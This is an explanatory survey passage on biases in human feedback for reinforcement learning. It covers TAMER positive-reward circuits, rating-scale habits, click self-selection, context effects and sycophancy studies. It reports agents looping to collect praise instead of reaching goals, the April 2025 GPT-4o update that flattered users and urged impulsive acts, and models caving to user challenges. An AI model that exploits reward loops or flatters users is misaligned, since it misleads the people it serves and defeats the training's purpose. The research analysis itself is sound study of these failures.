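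Knox and Stone first tested the idea on feedback that people had already given. Earlier, 19 people had taught TAMER to drive a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills before it can climb one. Knox and Stone trained new agents on each person's reward model, using different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, the agents for all 19 models performed as badly as possible, failing to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed. With 0.99, the agents for 18 of the models did equally badly. Yet for every model, the agent with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted human reward per attempt than the agent with a discount factor of 0. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five were going round in circuits.

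Those trainers had taught a short-sighted agent, and they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which the agents already used the discount factor being tested as people trained them. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. One key gave a reward of +1, another gave −1, and people could press repeatedly for emphasis. The researchers randomly assigned each trainer a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and stopped the session once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. They analysed data from 42 trainers.

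Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. A significantly larger share of robots reached the water all five times with a discount factor of 0 than with 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been due to chance. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, too few to detect a small difference.

Within each group, every trainer whose robot never reached the water had given a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any trainer whose robot did. If trainers had been praising good robots and punishing bad ones, the robots that failed would have received the lower ratios. The highest ratio at which a robot still reached the water also fell as the discount factor rose, as the theory of positive circuits predicts.

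After training, the researchers searched each reward model for loops with a positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83%. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives the same count in its results but 86.6% in its preview of the experiment. With a discount factor of 1, all 35 robots would have avoided the water forever, though many of the loops would have been harmless with a lower discount factor.

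The lean towards praise was also less fixed than the earlier experiments suggested. Everyone who trained a robot with a discount factor of 0 gave mostly praise, but most of those who trained robots with 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. Because the researchers assigned trainers at random, the trainers were most likely reacting to the robot. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

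### Fair feedback can make circuits too

Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment also created positive circuits, so a lean towards praise cannot be the only cause. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) suggests other causes. The researchers asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping on the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the trainer responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers scored these responses from −1 to 1.

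They then added up the responses to six moves that formed a loop, up the path and back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day the dog walked the loop. The total was still positive for 24 of the 37 people. The average fell to 0.67, partly because people gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved.

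A loop like this can occur even when the trainer praises and scolds with equal force. If a dog makes four right moves and two wrong ones in the loop, the total is still positive. Correcting a trainer's bias toward praise would therefore remove only some of these loops.

When asked, 92% of the trainers said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all, so they were not assuming that dogs care only about the next treat, either. Yet only one of the 39 gave feedback in a pattern suited to a dog trying to collect as much reward as possible. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mostly use reward to tell the learner that an action was right, and do not expect the learner to treat it as something to earn repeatedly. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later stated the same conclusion in the title of a longer article, *People teach with rewards and punishments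 as communication, not reinforcements*.

Seventeen people praised right moves and punished wrong ones, but another 17 praised the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. An agent that tried to maximize its total reward from this second group could walk up and down the path collecting praise. A short-sighted agent would also have trouble, because it would be praised for walking in either direction.

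### Short-sighted agents and tasks that never end

The easiest way to avoid positive circuits is to use a low discount factor, which Knox and Stone recommend for practical use. With a discount factor of 0, the agent doesn't count future rewards, so it only has to learn to predict the trainer's next response, which is much easier than planning.

A short-sighted agent makes more work for the trainer. It can learn which action the trainer likes in each situation, but not what the actions are for. A reward at the goal has no influence on an agent five steps away, so the trainer has to show approval or disapproval all along the route. If the route changes, the trainer has to start again.

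Knox and Stone's other remedy is to continue the task after the robot reaches the goal. In the maze, reaching the water had ended the task and any further praise, so they sent the robot back to the start to continue collecting rewards. If we do this in the earlier example, with +1 for each correct step and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that keeps walking to the goal and starting again collects a discounted total of 10. Pacing beside the goal is still worth only 1.58. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best.

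When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers, the disadvantage of planning ahead disappeared. Success no longer differed significantly between discount factors below 1, and robots with a discount factor of 0.99 succeeded completely most often. Robots with a discount factor of 1 did worse, as expected, because without discounting every policy that keeps earning reward forever has an unlimited total. Trainers who gave a larger share of praise now tended to train better robots, at least with discount factors up to 0.9. The improvement is unlikely to be due to the two experiments taking place at different times, possibly with different kinds of people, because at a discount factor of 0, where the change to the task makes no difference, the second set of trainers did slightly worse than the first.

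The far-sighted robots also learned something about the goal. The researchers started the robots that reliably reached the water from each of ten squares off their usual route. Of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the usual route, and nine of the 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 robots with a discount factor of 0.9 did, and none with a lower one. The first test is not conclusive, because robots with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training. Still, the far-sighted robots had learned where the water was, and a trainer who wants to avoid micromanagement needs an agent that can learn where its goal is.

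Sending the agent back to the start helps with only some kinds of feedback. If a trainer praises every step on the path equally, the agent gets as much reward for walking back and forth as for walking to the house, whether or not the task ends at the house.

### When the agent cannot plan everywhere

VI-TAMER could update the value of all 30 squares many times a second. A realistic task has too many situations for that, so most learning methods concentrate on those close to the agent's current one. Knox and Stone built a version that does the same, simulating 40-step routes from the robot's current square and updating only the squares along them.

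In the maze that never ended, with a discount factor of 0.99, this version did much worse. The median robot took 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for robots that planned over the whole maze. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again to blame. Every square began with a value of zero. The trainer's praise raised the values of the squares near the robot, while distant squares stayed at or near zero because the program rarely or never updated them. The robot stayed among familiar squares because they had higher values, so the trainer never had a chance to praise it for approaching the water.

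One possible solution is to start every square at a higher value, so that the robot predicts that unfamiliar places will be good. But a robot that explores everywhere will do many things its trainer has just discouraged, and the trainer may well lose patience. Knox and Stone suggest a milder version, in which each prediction starts at about the average reward, but they did not test it.

They also tested a maze with a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the original maze, a trainer could prevent the circuits by giving only punishment, because the robot could then stop losing points only by finishing. With the pit, the robot could end its losses sooner by falling in. Making the task continue without end helped here too, and the robots that also planned over the whole maze did best.

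When reaching the water or the pit did end the task, robots that planned only for nearby states were more likely to succeed than robots that planned for all states. Knox and Stone think the weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits, which would make the stronger planners' lower success rate a small-scale case of overoptimization.

### Reading punishment differently from praise

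A different approach is to change how the agent interprets punishment. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that praise means an action was good, while punishment means both that the action was bad and that the trainer now wants the learner to put things right.

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) programmed Sophie to respond to a clearly negative reward by lowering its estimate for the action, as usual, and then reversing the action if possible. Sophie could put down an object it had just picked up, for instance, but could not unmix ingredients. In an online experiment, 97 people trained either this version or the ordinary one. The new version averaged 4.37 failed attempts, compared with 6.94 for the ordinary one, and first succeeded after about 165 actions rather than about 209. It also took 12%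 fewer actions in total, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Fewer failures matter for a real robot because it can break things. Reversing an action also gives the trainer a visible response to punishment, and people who trained this version felt less ignored, according to MacQuarrie. But reversing actions does not remove positive circuits. In the earlier example, the robot steps away from the goal and earns −0.6. Reversing that move returns it to the square beside the goal, where it earns +1, completing the circuit. If its discount factor is above 0.86, it still has a reason to step away.

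An agent could avoid circuits by treating feedback as Ho and colleagues think people mean it. It would take praise to mean that the action was right in that situation and punishment to mean that it was wrong, and would never add them up. This is close to what TAMER does with a discount factor of 0, and it has the same weakness. The agent learns what to do in each place but not why, and trainers who praise every step on the path don't show it which way to go.

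Eggers and colleagues tried to correct the praise itself. Their version of TAMER gives each trainer a score, which falls when the trainer praises an action that was not the best. If the score gets too low, the program randomly turns some of the trainer's praise into punishment, and does this more often if the score stays low. They compared their version with ordinary TAMER in a small simulated world with pits and a monster, at three levels of praise. Their version did better when half or two-thirds of the feedback was positive, and equally well when the feedback was ideal. At two-thirds, though, its total reward was still below zero after ten attempts.

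The tests were brief. A more basic limitation is that the program judges whether praise was deserved by checking it against the true reward for each action, which the simulated world supplies. Most people who train an agent by hand do so because nobody has been able to specify that reward, and where it does exist, the agent could learn from it directly.

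## How people use rating scales, and who chooses to rate

The spread of ratings can mislead because of how people use the scale, as well as because of too much praise. Some people use more of the scale than others, and some say yes to almost anything. Survey researchers have long known about these habits, and Metz and colleagues conclude that we should expect them in ratings of AI systems too. Even fair ratings can mislead when people choose whether to give them.

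### Habits that people bring to a scale

*A Catalog of Biases in Questionnaires* (Choi and Pak, 2005) lists 48 kinds of bias in the questionnaires that public-health researchers use. One is a tendency to answer positively when asked about satisfaction, for example with family, career or marriage. The closest equivalent among people who rate a model's answers is leniency, the habit of giving everything a higher score than most raters would. A lenient rater who adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly.

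Raters also tend to avoid the extremes of a scale, a bias called end aversion. For example, they tick "agree" more readily than "strongly agree". On a five-point scale, a cautious rater might give 4 to an answer worth 5 and 2 to an answer worth 1, which halves the gap between them. If every rater did this, the learned differences in reward would be half as large, and developers could compensate by halving the penalty β. But if only some raters do it, a 4 means "excellent" from one person and "good" from another, and no single change to β will help.

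A ceiling effect occurs when the scale has no room left for a better score. On a five-point scale, a lenient rater who wants to add 1.5 to answers worth 4 and 5 has to give both a 5, and no later calculation on those scores can recover which was better. Otherwise harmless leniency therefore destroys information near the top of the scale, where more answers belong as models improve. Choi and Pak describe a related problem with coarse scales, where three points may fail to separate people whom ten points would. They also note that an odd number of points invites neutral answers while an even number makes people take sides, and that researchers disagree about which is better.

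Some people are also prone to agree with whatever a question suggests. Suppose that raters who think about it would call a good answer helpful 90% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, but that 30% of all replies are an automatic yes. The figures become 93% and 58%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 35. Choi and Pak's remedy is to mix positive and negative statements. If half the questions ask whether the answer is unhelpful, an automatic yes counts against an answer as often as for it, and the favourable figures become 78% and 43%. The push towards approval is gone, but the gap is still 35 points, because automatic replies carry no information about quality. (This habit differs from liking answers that agree with one's own opinions, which is an effect of context.)

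These findings come from surveys in which people mostly describe themselves, so they don't show how strong the same habits are in people who judge a machine. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, found many papers that mentioned such biases but none that had measured them in RLHF. They suspect that asking raters for approval encourages automatic agreement. They also describe "straightlining", in which a rater gives the same response every time to get through the work.

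### Putting different raters on one scale

Leniency causes problems when developers pool scores from several people. Suppose a lenient rater gives two answers 4 and 5, and a strict rater gives two other answers 2 and 3. A reward model trained on all four scores learns to score the lenient rater's worse answer above the strict rater's better one.

Subtracting each rater's mean score can correct for differences in strictness. Suppose one rater gives two answers a 4 and a 5, and another gives two different answers a 2 and a 3. The means are 4.5 and 2.5, so after subtraction each rater has one answer at −0.5 and one at +0.5, and the two better answers tie. This is correct only if the two raters received equally good answers. The rater who seems strict may be a doctor who gets the hard medical questions, on which the model does badly. In that case the original scores may have been right, and the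 subtraction wrongly places the doctor's 3 above the other rater's 4.

Random assignment prevents this kind of mismatch only on average. If answer quality has a standard deviation of one point, the difference in average quality between two raters' batches has a standard error of 1 point with two answers per batch, 0.2 with 50, and 0.1 with 200. Dividing each rater's scores by their spread can similarly correct for raters who avoid extreme scores, provided the batches are also equally varied. Neither calculation can distinguish between answers to which a rater gave the same top score.

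Metz and colleagues suggest a reference set of behaviours whose correct scores researchers already have. If the lenient rater scores the reference set one point too high and the strict rater one point too low, correcting for this turns both pairs in the example into 3 and 4. This works without random assignment, but someone has to decide the correct scores, and raters must be as lenient or strict with the reference set as with everything else.

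### BASIL

A learner can also estimate a trainer's generosity while it trains. Watson (2021), in *Bias Adaptive Statistical Inference Learning Agents for Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced a method called BASIL, which treats feedback as the sum of two parts:

feedback = estimated utility of the action + bias

The bias is drawn at random from a distribution whose parameters the learner doesn't know. If the distribution is normal, these parameters are the mean, which is how generous the trainer usually is, and the spread. Strictly speaking, only the mean is a bias, and the spread is noise.

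A constant bonus can mislead even an agent that never plans ahead. If the agent predicts zero for actions it has not tried, a bad action that earned polite praise will look better than any untried one. Watson compared BASIL with ordinary TAMER in Tetris, using an artificial trainer whose feedback the program distorted by varying amounts. BASIL learned quickly under distortions that stopped TAMER from learning. In *The BASIL technique*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Kentucky, Watson (2023) extended the tests to human trainers, more tasks and other learning methods, including deep learning. BASIL again learned quickly when the bias followed a normal distribution, and it resisted some other distortions.

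An artificial trainer is an easy test when its errors have the shape that the learner assumes. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues warn that synthetic feedback in general leaves out the fatigue, distraction and delay of real people. No amount of feedback can separate the overall level of the utilities from the trainer's mean bias, because adding 1 to the utility of every action and subtracting 1 from the mean bias predicts exactly the same feedback. The learner needs other information to set the level. This doesn't matter for an agent that simply takes the best-looking action, but if an agent plans ahead in a task with an end, a wrong level is enough to create loops of actions with positive total reward. A learner that uses a single bias distribution for every action will also miss a trainer who is generous only towards certain kinds of action.

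### Who clicks

Live trainers and paid raters judge what researchers put in front of them. Users of a chatbot can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down if they feel like it, and most of the time they may not. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied and that 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 5% of the 3,000 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. That makes 70 positive clicks and 150 negative ones, so only about 32% of clicks are positive although 70% of users are satisfied. In general,

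odds of a positive click = odds of satisfaction × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

which here gives 7/3 × 1/5, or 0.47. A developer who knew the ratio of the click rates could work backwards to the 70%. The clicks alone don't reveal it, because a product that satisfied only 32% of its users would also produce 32% positive clicks if everyone were equally likely to click.

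Swapping the two click rates would make 92% of clicks positive, so self-selection can skew feedback in either direction. The surplus of praise in Sophie's Kitchen is therefore a poor guide to how chatbot users will click. The 18 participants had agreed to teach a robot, wanted it to succeed and responded to many of its actions, whereas chatbot users have not agreed to teach the chatbot.

If the click rates are the same for every answer, selection does little harm to training. An answer that satisfied 80% of users instead of 70% would still rank higher, because 44% of its clicks would be positive instead of 32%. Selection does more harm when some kinds of answer attract more clicks than others for reasons unrelated to quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers repeatedly improved chat models already in public use, describes users who often skipped the thumbs-up when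 the model asked a clarifying question and clicked only on the concrete answer that followed. A reward model trained on those clicks came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions, even where asking would have helped.

The ratio of positive to negative clicks also varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict clicks by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answer. If every answer to a prompt receives the same bonus for its use, the bonus cancels out in training, but the reward model has learned little about the quality of answers. An answer that steered the conversation towards a well-liked use might also receive that use's bonus. The reward models also relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

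In a small study, predicted thumbs-up rates had agreed well with the developers' usual reward model about which chat models were better, so none of this was obvious from the overall figures. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, but kept them as one of several scores for choosing among answers the model had already generated.

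Rare clicks also provide information slowly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on heart reactions, which its developers chose because hearts were plainly positive, correlated with longer-term satisfaction and were numerous enough in total, though sparse. Suppose that 1% of satisfied users leave a heart and nobody else does. Answers that satisfy 70% and 80% of users then get hearts 0.7% and 0.8% of the time. To separate these two rates by two standard errors, a developer would have to show each kind of answer to about 60,000 people. If everyone reported whether they were satisfied, about 150 people for each kind would be enough.

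### What silence means

If most people say nothing, it would help to know what their silence means. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model trainers who sometimes withhold feedback. The trainer misjudges whether an action was right with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right and μ₋ if it seemed wrong. This gives

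P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The table is based on a 5% error rate and the assumption that the action was as likely to be right as wrong before the trainer could respond.

| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance that a silent trainer saw a right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
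| Praises and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 86% |

A trainer's silence can mean disapproval, approval or nothing at all. To find out how people give feedback, Loftin and colleagues asked them to teach a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer usually rewarded right moves and usually ignored wrong ones. In another 93, the trainer usually responded to both. Only six sessions were mostly punishment. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, whose members often learn to train with rewards alone, which helps explain why so many sessions relied on rewards. Among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, about 86% of sessions mixed rewards and punishment and 11% were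 mostly rewards. Whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no clear difference.

Loftin and colleagues then built I-SABL, a learner that infers what a trainer's silence means. It uses explicit feedback to identify the right move in some situations, checks whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right or wrong moves there, and interprets silence elsewhere accordingly. In a study in which 26 people completed at least one session, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. With simulated trainers who mostly praised, a similar pair of learners needed 69 and 153 steps, respectively, to identify the right policy in a larger task. A learner that wrongly assumed the trainer mostly punished took every silence after a mistake as approval, so it failed in most runs.

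Another experiment pointed to the opposite reading of silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge recorded moves in the game Pac-Man. On average, people were silent 30% of the time. Agents learned better when the program took silence to mean "good", even when the researchers had told people that it would take silence to mean the move could have been better. However, this result may be due more to the recordings than to the people. The recorded moves were better than random, and labelling all of them good worked better than labelling all of them bad.

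Almost everything a developer can learn from a chatbot's feedback button comes from the few users who press it. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users press the button, learning that a user did not press it raises the chance that the user was satisfied from 70% to only 70.9%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' clicks may have helped make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

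In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

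This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not establish it. The company called it an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It did not report training the same update without the clicks, how much weight the new signal had, or what share of users clicked. Even if the clicks caused the problem, the people who clicked may have differed from those who did not, or users in general may prefer agreement, as experiments with raters also suggest. *CharacterFlywheel* adds a third possibility from other chat models. Users of those models tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, and the developers say this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

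Users' clicks also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, with good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' results. If clicks reward flattery during training, a flattering model will also tend to do well on a test that counts clicks.

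### What comparisons fix and what they lose

OpenAI checked side-by-side preferences, among other measures, before release, so comparisons evidently don't prevent every problem. They also don't correct for selection bias if users can decline to compare. For example, if 60% of users prefer answer A, but those who prefer B are twice as likely to respond, A wins only 43% of the recorded comparisons.

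Comparisons remove most of the problems with rating scales. A lenient rater is lenient toward both answers, so the leniency cancels out, and there are no extreme scores to avoid. Raters can also choose between two excellent answers that would both have scored 5. They can't agree with everything, although a rater in a hurry can still pick the answer on the left every time.

A comparison shows which of two answers a rater prefers, but it doesn't measure how good either one is. If both answers are dangerous, one of them still wins. This doesn't matter when training only has to choose between answers to the same prompt, but a developer deciding whether either answer is fit to release needs a rating or some other absolute standard. An agent deciding whether to continue a task or stop may need one as well.

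Comparisons also don't directly rank answers that nobody has compared with each other. If the lenient and the strict rater had each picked the better of their two answers, the false ranking of the 4 above the 3 would not have arisen. But their choices would give no information about how one rater's answers compare with the other's. A reward model would still score all four answers, and it would have to infer the missing ranking from comparisons of similar answers.

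## Judgments that depend on context

Contextual bias comes from the circumstances of a judgment, such as what the rater happens to know, the wording of the instructions, or an opinion the user has just expressed. Metz and colleagues warn that these circumstances can confound feedback. Asking raters to compare two answers doesn't cancel the bias when a circumstance improves their opinion of one answer more than the other.

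### Confounding and legitimate context

A circumstance confounds feedback when it affects people's judgments and is more common with some outputs than others, so that its effect looks like a difference in quality. Suppose a developer tests two equally good chat models. People give either model an average rating of 4.0 on weekdays and 4.4 at weekends, when they are more relaxed. If 80% of model A's ratings come from weekdays and 80% of model B's from weekends, A averages 4.08 and B 4.32.

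The day affects both how generously people rate and which model they see. Together these effects skew the comparison, though neither would alone, because more generous ratings would benefit both models equally and a change of model would leave the averages the same. The developer can remove the second effect by choosing a model at random for each user, or can compare one model's weekday ratings with the other's. That comparison requires a record of the day, which is why Metz and colleagues want developers to record contextual factors alongside the feedback.

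If weekend users also particularly like jokes, side-by-side comparisons would not remove that effect, and the reward for joking would depend on what share of the comparisons came from weekends.

Context should often affect which answer a person prefers. A beginner who asks how to install a program needs a simpler answer than a system administrator does, so the beginner is right to prefer one, and removing that preference by averaging across users would make the model worse. Context causes bias when it changes which answer looks better without changing which answer is better. The same circumstance can do both, since a beginner needs a simple answer but is also less likely to spot a mistake in it.

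A reward model can learn to score a simple answer differently for beginners only if something in the prompt indicates that the user is a beginner. Otherwise, it has to give the answer the same score for everyone.

### What raters see and what the instructions ask

It is hard to show that context has changed a judgment when nobody knows the right answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching people how a simple delivery game was scored, then asking them to compare short clips of play. Everyone had the same goal, so any difference between groups had to come from how people applied it.

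In one of their illustrations, each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. A vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In one clip, it drives two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on each move, for a total of 0 points. In the other, it drives two moves towards the goal and loses 2 points. A rater who adds up the points in each clip will favour the detour, while one who considers the rest of the game will favour the direct route, because the best possible final score is 42 after the detour and 44 after the direct clip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with one point of score as one point of reward, each rater picks the clip they favour 88% of the time.

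The researchers showed one group the points total of each clip, showed another how far each clip fell short of the best play, and showed a third no numbers. They analysed choices from 124 people. Nobody had told participants to use the numbers, but their choices became significantly more consistent with whichever number they saw. Training people to calculate one of the numbers had a similar effect. Changing only the question also moved choices in the intended direction, though the effect was significant only in some settings.

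Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to use this influence deliberately, to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the program that learns from them. They also cite experiments in which people changed their judgments because they believed they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own view to teach it a norm.

People's labels for text also depend on how the task is designed and how the text is worded. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compares five versions of a task in which people labelled hate speech and offensive language. The share of text labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of language models trained on each set of labels. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people scored the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning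 but different wording, and their average scores differed by 17.7 points. The difference was statistically significant for only one pair, and two pairs are too few to show how large such effects usually are.

People's preferences also depend on whether they rate outputs separately or rank them against each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings and rankings of the same outputs and found that they contradicted each other in about 60% of the feedback data. This figure overstates the conflict because it includes cases where only one method produced a tie. People called two outputs equal in 40.8% of cases when rating them and 30.9% when ranking them, so at least about a tenth of the cases differ for this reason alone. When the ratings favoured one output, the ranking agreed more often than not.

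When people hear a response as audio, how it sounds may affect how they rate its content. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged responses as text and as audio. For the same response, people who thought the recording sounded better also tended to rate the response itself higher. This could also be because some people gave more generous ratings for both.

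### The options a rater could have chosen

A choice also depends on which alternatives the person considers. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper considered both, so it concludes the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

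Suppose a shopper who saw both packs would buy the flashy one 88% of the time if they liked flashy packaging and 12% of the time if they wanted good value. A robot starts by treating the two tastes as equally likely. If it mistakenly assumes the shopper saw both packs, one purchase of the flashy pack raises its probability that the shopper likes flashy packaging to 88%. If the shopper saw only that pack, the purchase isn't evidence of either taste, and the probability should stay at 50%.

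Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for a robot's error about which options a person was choosing from. To find out when this error matters, they simulated people who demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and robots that inferred the person's goals from the route. They measured how much true reward each robot lost by assuming the wrong set of available routes instead of the right one. A negative loss means the error increased the reward.

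| Who had the best route among their options | The robot's assumed options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Too few | 0.04 |
| Person and robot | Too many | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Robot only | Too many | 0.23 |
| Robot only | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The first two losses cancel exactly because of a result that Freedman and colleagues prove. If the person would demonstrate the same route from either set of options, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely, though a particular robot may still incur a loss.

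The large loss in the last row arises when the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad. If the robot leaves out the other bad route and assumes that several better ones were available, the person appears to have chosen the worst option. In one simulation, the robot inferred that the person wanted a long journey with a lot of lava. The worst loss of this kind was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when the robot's assumed set contained all of the person's real options and some others. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. However, the median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour. The researchers also chose most of the sets at random instead of copying what real people overlook.

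Comparisons avoid the simplest form of this problem, because the developer knows which two answers the rater was shown. But if the rater picks one answer after only skimming the other, the reward model will be trained as if the rater had properly considered both.

### Agreement with the user

A belief that the user states in the prompt can affect how people judge an answer, and it also affects which answers a model gives. A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user may be responding to its accuracy, since the user may be right.

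In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. The researchers then looked for a cause in the human comparisons used to train such models.

Researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4 which was more truthful, more polite, closer to the user's beliefs, and so on for 23 features. They then fitted a logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward written as a weighted sum of the features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same share as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

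No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone predicted more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. Because the regression controlled for truthfulness, the fact that users are often right doesn't fully explain the effect of agreement, at least to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which answers were true. A 6-point bias is small, but training can amplify it, as Shapira and colleagues showed.

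Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgments. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of the advantage in this widely quoted figure may have come from fuller and better writing, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model.

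Answers that agreed with the user usually lost to corrections that explained why the user was wrong, but they still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true.

Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five crowd-workers judged each pair, without internet access. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no opinion of their own to defend, and their mistakes seem to reflect ignorance more than vanity. Letting raters check facts could reduce such mistakes, but a rater who likes to hear their own views repeated might still prefer agreement.

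Sharma and colleagues also changed the reward model's scores by adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them. When they used the scores to choose among several answers, the chosen answers were consistently less sycophantic with this opening than without it.

### Newer measurements of agreement

The 2023 analysis covered one dataset and did not separate cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, in a project meant to capture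 differences in values.

A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

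| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the gap there was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that Cheng and colleagues found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers in four datasets.

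The datasets may differ partly because the raters had different roles. Someone voting for a favourite model may judge as a user, while someone in a study of values may judge more carefully. This explanation is still a guess, because the datasets also contain different users, claims and answers, and nobody has given the same pairs of answers to raters under all three sets of instructions.

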